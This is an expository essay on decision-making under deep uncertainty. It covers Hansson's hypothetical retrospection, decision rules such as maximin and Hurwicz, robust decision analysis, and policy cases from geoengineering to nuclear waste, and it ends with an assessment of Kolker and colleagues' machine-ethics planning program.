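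These arguments give people reasons for their scores, but two careful people could still weigh those reasons differently. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz suggests that the arguments a person accepts, and the coherent position they form, can show what Hansson's degrees of unacceptability mean in practice. People could then at least trace a disagreement over a score to a particular premise.

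### How far ahead should people look?

Nobody can examine every branch indefinitely. Hansson thinks the search will usually stop well short of the far future, because the effects of choosing one option over another become more uncertain over time. As they do, the differences in value between branches generally shrink, and distant viewpoints have less influence on the decision.

This fits badly with one of his own signs of a serious possibility, which is that its effects have no limit in time. A stable pesticide or a genetically altered earthworm could do harm for centuries. If people consider only the next thirty years because they can't predict the details beyond that, they may leave out much of what made the danger serious.

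Hansson limits his claim to typical cases. He also considers future times when the decision-maker is no longer around, and imagines an evaluator with the same moral standards. Someone could therefore look back on the earthworm from a time when it has spread too far to be removed. They could ask whether people were justified in making a change they could not reverse, but they would not learn what harm the earthworm does. The people alive at that time might judge by different values, and Hansson's method gives those values no authority over the present decision.

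### Best cases and worst cases

Decision theorists have simpler rules for choosing without probabilities. Betz treats these rules as premises in arguments that people can weigh against other arguments, including ones that are not about consequences. Brun and Betz point out that an argument with a weaker factual premise generally needs a stronger, more questionable principle. For example, it is fairly easy to accept that people should avoid an action that will certainly cause a disaster, but much harder to accept that they should avoid any action that could cause one.

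Maximin is a principle of the more demanding kind. A refined version, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, but it is just as cautious. Betz cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who would use maximin only if reliable probabilities are missing, people care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes. The nanodevice case would probably not meet the second condition, since patients who might be cured care a great deal about the possible gains.

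Cass Sunstein similarly warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating a worst case can impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or create new uncertain risks. The worst case also depends on what people are willing to count as possible, and Betz cites Hansson's 1997 argument that this judgment can affect a decision as much as the choice of rule does.

The Hurwicz rule takes the best case into account as well. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951, and according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he derived a surprisingly strong restriction from axioms that seem weak and plausible. The rule gives each option a weighted mean:

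β × value of the best case + (1 − β) × value of the worst case

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the worst case counts, as in maximin, and at 1 only the best case does.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deploying the nanodevices is worth 10 at best and −20 at worst. A trial is worth 6 at best and −4 at worst, and abandoning the devices leaves things as they are, at 0.

- If β is 0.2, deployment gets −14, the trial gets −2 and abandonment wins with 0.
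- If β is 0.5, deployment gets −5 and the trial wins with 1.
- If β is 0.9, the trial gets 5 and deployment wins with 7.

β expresses how much weight someone gives to hope compared with fear. No fact about nanodevices determines it, yet in this example the choice depends entirely on β. The rule also ignores all the outcomes between the two extremes.

Another difference from Hansson's method is that abandonment gets a neutral 0 here, even if the devices would have cured people. In hypothetical retrospection, people judge a decision against its alternatives, so they can criticise abandonment for the cures it prevented.

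### Testing options against many futures

Robust decision analysis lets analysts examine far more futures than a person can imagine. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in a 2003 book for RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert also wrote a chapter on it for *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), edited by Marchau, Walker and colleagues. Analysts use a computer model to see how each option performs under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands. They look for the conditions in which an option does badly and try to improve it. They usually aim for an option that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the future that seems most likely.

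Betz calls this a systematic form of hypothetical retrospection. The resemblance is clearest in the search for failures. A water agency might find that a planned reservoir is adequate in most futures but runs dry when rainfall declines and the population grows quickly. Hansson would want the agency to examine that combination, because the plan is hardest to defend there.

Computers make the search much more thorough, but a danger that nobody put into the model will be missing from every future it simulates, just as the gas was missing from the factory managers' first calculation. The model also won't show whether the agency treated people fairly unless the analysts found a way to represent fairness.

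Counting successes also requires an assumption about probabilities, even though the method is meant for cases where they are missing. If one option works in 900 futures out of 1,000 and another works in 700, that is a good reason to choose the first only if the futures it fails in are not much more likely than the others. The count also treats all failures alike. Betz cites Martin Peterson's argument that trying to minimise the probability of harm runs into difficulty when some harms are worse than others. A plan that leads to brief water shortages in 100 futures could be much better than one that leads to deaths in 50.

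### Postponing or dividing the decision

Hirsch Hadorn's chapter, "Temporal strategies for decision making", is about how people can extend decisions over time when they don't have to settle everything at once. They can postpone a decision until they know more, make a provisional one and reconsider it later, or divide the decision into steps.

Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, writes that under great uncertainty people may not know, among other things, when to decide, whether to gather more information first, or whether to split the decision into smaller ones. Traditional decision theory assumes that these questions are already settled.

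Postponing a decision about the nanodevices would make sense if animal studies could soon show whether they are toxic. But waiting also has different possible outcomes. If the devices turn out to be safe, someone will have to defend the delay to the families of patients who died in the meantime. The delay will be easier to defend if researchers used the time to learn something.

A provisional decision lets people act now and change course later. In *Sequential climate change policy*, Parson and Karwat argue that because climate and energy systems combine uncertainty with long lags, governments will have to revise their climate policies repeatedly over several decades as science and technology change. They note that most studies have examined simple cases with only two decision points at fixed times.

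The staged trial divides the decision by letting doctors begin with a few patients who have no other treatment, then decide about wider use after seeing the results. This works only if the early steps are informative and reversible. A two-year trial would miss toxic effects that take fifteen years to appear. A small release of the altered earthworm might be no safer than a large one, because the worms could spread by themselves.

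People also need to know whether they will follow their own plan. Hansson describes someone who has decided to go to the gym twice a week and is wondering whether to buy a twelve-month card. The card is cheaper than paying for each visit if the person keeps going, but a waste of money otherwise. Buying it might also strengthen the person's resolve. Hansson finds reasonable arguments both for treating the future visits as something the person controls and for treating them as something the person can only predict.

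A company that plans to stop its nanodevice trial at the first sign of toxicity has a similar problem, because its managers may find reasons to continue after spending a great deal of money. As Kolker and colleagues report, Hansson allows people to include branches in which they later choose differently. The managers could therefore imagine looking back from a future in which they ignored the warning signs, and ask whether they should have given an independent body the power to stop the trial.

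## How well do the methods serve for poorly understood technologies?

The coolants and the nanodevices are simplified examples with only a few options and possible futures. In the second half of the book, five contributors turn to real policy problems. Three of the problems involve technologies whose effects nobody can predict well: climate geoengineering, synthetic biology and the disposal of nuclear waste.

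### Geoengineering

Geoengineering poses other difficulties besides undiscovered dangers. Elliott (2016), in *Climate Geoengineering*, argues that argument analysis can help with a wide variety of questions in the debate. People have to decide how to describe and frame the problem, which values and principles should guide them, and how to reach a decision fairly and legitimately.

Judgments about a poorly understood technology depend heavily on how the choice is framed. Spreading particles through the stratosphere looks reckless compared with rapidly cutting emissions, but less so compared with unchecked warming. Argument analysis can also test the reasons for a procedure, such as giving every affected country a vote, though it can't make governments accept the result.

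Hansson's signs of a serious possibility are some help too. The particles would affect the whole planet and disturb a complex system. Their novelty is less clear, because large volcanic eruptions also put reflective particles into the stratosphere, and scientists can study the effects. But an eruption's particles fall out within a few years, whereas a cooling programme might last for decades. Unchecked warming would also affect the whole planet and disturb the same system, so the signs are a reason to take both dangers seriously but don't show which is worse.

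A separate project used argument analysis to map the arguments for and against climate engineering across the whole debate. Betz and Cacean finished the project's report for the German research ministry in spring 2011 and based their book (2012) on it. Each chapter of the report covered one part of the debate. Policymakers could use the map to see whether a position they were considering was coherent.

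Argunet's *Mapping the Climate Engineering Controversy* (2013) called such techniques "very helpful in compiling assessment reports". This is the project's opinion of its own work, and it concerns writing reports rather than whether the ministry made better decisions. Betz and Cacean counted 44 new articles on geoengineering in 2011 alone, and described their analysis as preliminary and in need of continuous updates. If new findings overturn a premise, an analyst can still use the map to see which conclusions depended on it.

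Betz also wrote a 2012 article on the "arm the future" argument that people should research these techniques now so that a later generation can use them in an emergency. If nobody can say how likely the emergency is, or whether the techniques would work, this is a mere possibility argument. A critic could reply with the alternative effect that governments might cut emissions less if they believed they had a remedy in reserve. It is hard to say which possibility is more plausible, but social scientists can at least study how governments behave when they expect a technical solution.

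### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology aims to design organisms, or parts of organisms, that do not exist in nature. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn describe it as a field of research that will become a policy problem. Armin Grunwald writes in the title of his chapter that "valid prospective knowledge" and "common values" are absent. The field is partly basic science and partly engineering, so people often have to discuss it before anyone knows what the products will be. Grunwald wants them to examine both the ethical questions and the predictions themselves, including what kind of knowledge the predictions contain and how uncertain they are.

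These two gaps make Hansson's symmetry tests hard to apply. Line 4 of each test compares how plausible two possibilities are, which is difficult without knowledge of the future. Line 5 compares how urgent they are, which is difficult without common values. Someone who fears an artificial microbe and someone who hopes it will produce cheap medicine may therefore disagree about both lines.

The tests should work better once someone proposes a particular organism, because biologists can then ask whether it could survive outside the laboratory, as they could with Hansson's altered earthworm. For the field as a whole, the tests can probably do little more than show that neither the fears nor the hopes are enough to justify a decision.

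### Nuclear waste

Kristin Shrader-Frechette's chapter is about million-year predictions and the assessment of uncertainty in cleaning up a nuclear waste site. According to *Challenges in Uncertainty and the Science of Nuclear Waste Disposal*, assessments of deep underground repositories in the United States and other countries covered 10,000 years in the 1990s and have since come to cover a million. Even when the standard was 10,000 years, a board of the US National Academy of Sciences warned of a "scientific trap", fearing that the public would come to expect more certainty about safety than science could provide.

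Long before the book appeared, Shrader-Frechette's *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment* (1992) examined the dispute between the US government and citizens of Nevada over a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. She argued that some of the expert judgments were bad science, and that nobody knew enough about geology or the behaviour of institutions to make predictions even for 1,000 years. She concluded that permanent disposal was impossible at that time.

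The conclusion that nobody should bury the waste requires a further premise, such as that people should not bury waste at a site unless they can predict that it will be safe. Whether this premise is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Waste that stays on the surface needs guards and maintenance, and Shrader-Frechette herself says that people can't predict how institutions will behave over such periods. The waste could escape whether or not people bury it, and the test of alternative causes is a way to find replies of this kind.

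Her argument therefore seems stronger against producing more waste than against burying existing waste. Dividing the decision into steps might help. People could bury the waste so that later generations can retrieve it, though a repository that is easier to reopen may also be easier to misuse.

### Floods, banks and cities

Doorn's chapter, *Reasoning about Uncertainty in Flood Risk Governance*, deals with floods, a more familiar danger. Experts broadly agree that floods are becoming more likely and more damaging in many parts of the world, but the conditions that produce them are still uncertain in several ways. Doorn considers strategies that flood managers already use and others they could adopt. Her lessons concern the division of responsibilities, public participation and the politics of flood protection. They are largely about who should decide and who should act, which a calculation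 of expected damage would not show.

Michael Schefczyk's chapter on stabilising financial markets examines decisions from the 2008 crisis. Hansson's requirement to judge a decision by the information available when it was made helps guard against blaming officials for failing to foresee events that now seem obvious.

Governments also create uncertainty for other people, which most discussions of decision-making overlook. Moroni and Chiffi (2022), in *Uncertainty and Planning*, point out that city planners must cope with an unpredictable city while trying not to make life less predictable for its residents. Moroni and Chiffi recommend simple, stable rules that mostly forbid certain harms, because such rules require less knowledge than detailed instructions do.

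One of their examples is an Italian building code that requires owners of large gardens or courtyards to collect rainwater and specifies the system's minimum capacity. A simpler rule would forbid using drinking water to water gardens and clean courtyards. Owners could then choose their own technology, including one the planners had never heard of. This approach is attractive when technology is changing quickly, but it works only if planners know which harm to forbid.

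Moroni and Chiffi also have a doubt about setting goals. In 2005 Edvardsson and Hansson proposed that a good goal should be precise, possible to evaluate, possible to approach and motivating. Moroni and Chiffi note that in highly uncertain and complex situations it may be difficult to judge whether a goal helps people achieve what they want.

### What can the case studies show?

In the five case studies, the book's own contributors apply its tools without comparing them with another method. The studies can show that the tools apply to real debates and raise questions that an expected value calculation leaves out, but not that a government would decide better with these tools than with, for example, cost-benefit analysis and generous safety margins.

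A fair comparison would be hard to design, because the way a technology turns out is not enough to show whether the decision about it was reasonable. Researchers could give two groups of advisers the same information about a proposed technology, ask only one group to reconstruct the arguments, and see which group notices more missing options and unstated premises. A similar experiment could test Hansson's hope that hypothetical retrospection helps people agree.

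Michael Greenberg reviewed Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn's book in 2017 for *Risk Analysis*, a journal in the field whose usual methods the book criticises. One reader of the editors' online summary commented that policy analysts presumably use arguments informally already, and that the proposal sounded good but "still a bit vague". Brun and Betz partly answer the reasonable question of how much a systematic approach adds, since they identified a premise that the debaters' handbook had omitted when they reconstructed the nuclear power debate.

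Other philosophers have taken up parts of Hansson's work. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on severe uncertainty, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) list hypothetical retrospection among the most relevant methods for making decisions without meaningful probabilities. They also mention Hansson's signs of a serious possibility when discussing the weaknesses of the precautionary principle. But they call moral argument under severe uncertainty an emerging field in which much remains to be done. In the same issue, Viola Schiaffonati discusses autonomous robots, whose behaviour in complex surroundings is hard to predict. She argues that exploring such technologies requires a new account of experiments.

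Some recent work on AI policy draws on the older argumentative turn of Fischer and Forester. *Deciding how to respond (2025)* offers policymakers a three-phase framework for deliberating about AI systems. It argues that purely deductive reasoning cannot deal with messy problems in which causes and effects are not proportional.

This criticism applies less clearly to Brun and Betz than to experts who think they can derive a policy from technical facts alone, a view Brun and Betz also reject. Brun and Betz reconstruct arguments so that the conclusions follow from the premises, but a premise can state that a small change may have enormous effects.

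### Hypothetical retrospection as a computer program

In 2023 Kolker and colleagues turned hypothetical retrospection into a program for machines that have to make ethical choices. A user supplies the possible actions, the branches that could follow from each, their probabilities, and one or more moral theories. The program then does the following:

1. For each branch, it generates an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable.
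2. It checks each argument against the branches of the other actions. The argument fails if another action led to a better result according to one of the moral theories and also had better prospects according to that theory at the time of the decision.
3. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the branches whose arguments survive, and it chooses the action with the highest total.

The condition about prospects in step 2 means that bad luck alone does not make a choice indefensible.

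Kolker and colleagues tried the program on an invented case. A student logs on to a university's automated library the night before a test. The system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It could recommend the book, but this would mean using their borrowing records without permission.

If the system recommends the book, there is a 60 percent chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70 percent chance of passing with the book and 30 percent without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 30 to 54 percent. There is also a 5 percent chance that the other students will find out. The table shows the resulting expected values when a pass is worth 1.

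| Value of others finding out | Recommend | Ignore the book | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

In all three cases the program chooses the option with the higher expected value, as it always will with a single utilitarian theory and a single scale of value. An argument fails only if some other action had a higher expected value, so no argument for the action with the highest expected value fails. Any action with a lower expected value has at least one branch that is worse than some branch of the best action, and the argument for that branch fails. In this simple form, looking back therefore explains the choice but does not change it.

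The method contributes more when moral theories conflict. In another run, Kolker and colleagues added a strict rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book breaks this rule in every branch, so all the arguments for it fail and its total is 0. Ignoring the book is defensible only in the branch where the student passes anyway, which gives it a total of 0.3. The program therefore ignores the book.

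Hansson's 2007 formula for settling a dilemma compares the seriousness of each option's worst violation, whereas the program adds up the probabilities of the defensible branches. Suppose one option has a 1 percent chance of an indefensible disaster and another has a 2 percent chance of an indefensible nuisance. The program would choose the first. Hansson's formula would probably choose the second, which seems much more sensible.

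Kolker and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Combining incompatible moral theories can produce the worst of both. The program doesn't search for branches, and it looks back only from the end of each one, so it may miss a harm that someone suffers along the way and is later compensated for.

That last limit matters most for a poorly understood technology. The program accepts rough expressions such as "probable", which it treats as about 75 percent, give or take 12 percentage points. But someone still has to think of the possible outcomes first, as in robust decision analysis.

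In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extended the method from single choices to sequences of actions and tested it on a dilemma from the ethics literature. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he would have to steal it, which would put her life at risk.

The program scores each plan by the probability that it ends in a branch someone could justifiably criticise, counting a branch more than once if there are several objections to it. When both lives had equal priority, the program chose theft, which scored 0.109. The researchers suggest that the score was above zero because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway. When Carla's life had priority, the program's plan was for Hal to wait at home.

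When a strict rule against stealing had the same priority as the two lives, Hal still chose to steal, but the score rose to 0.237. When the rule allowed theft if he paid compensation, he left the larger of two possible payments and the score was 0.147. In the published results, Carla's life also had a lower priority than Hal's in that run, so the new rule may not explain the whole improvement.

These results show that the program responds to different moral priorities in understandable ways. They provide little evidence about how well it handles great uncertainty, because the researchers supplied every outcome and probability. They also don't show whether the method helps people agree, since no group used it to settle a dispute. The program solved the insulin problem in less than a tenth of a second, but that problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of possible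 histories can grow exponentially as problems get larger, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the current version only for small problems that need closer ethical scrutiny.
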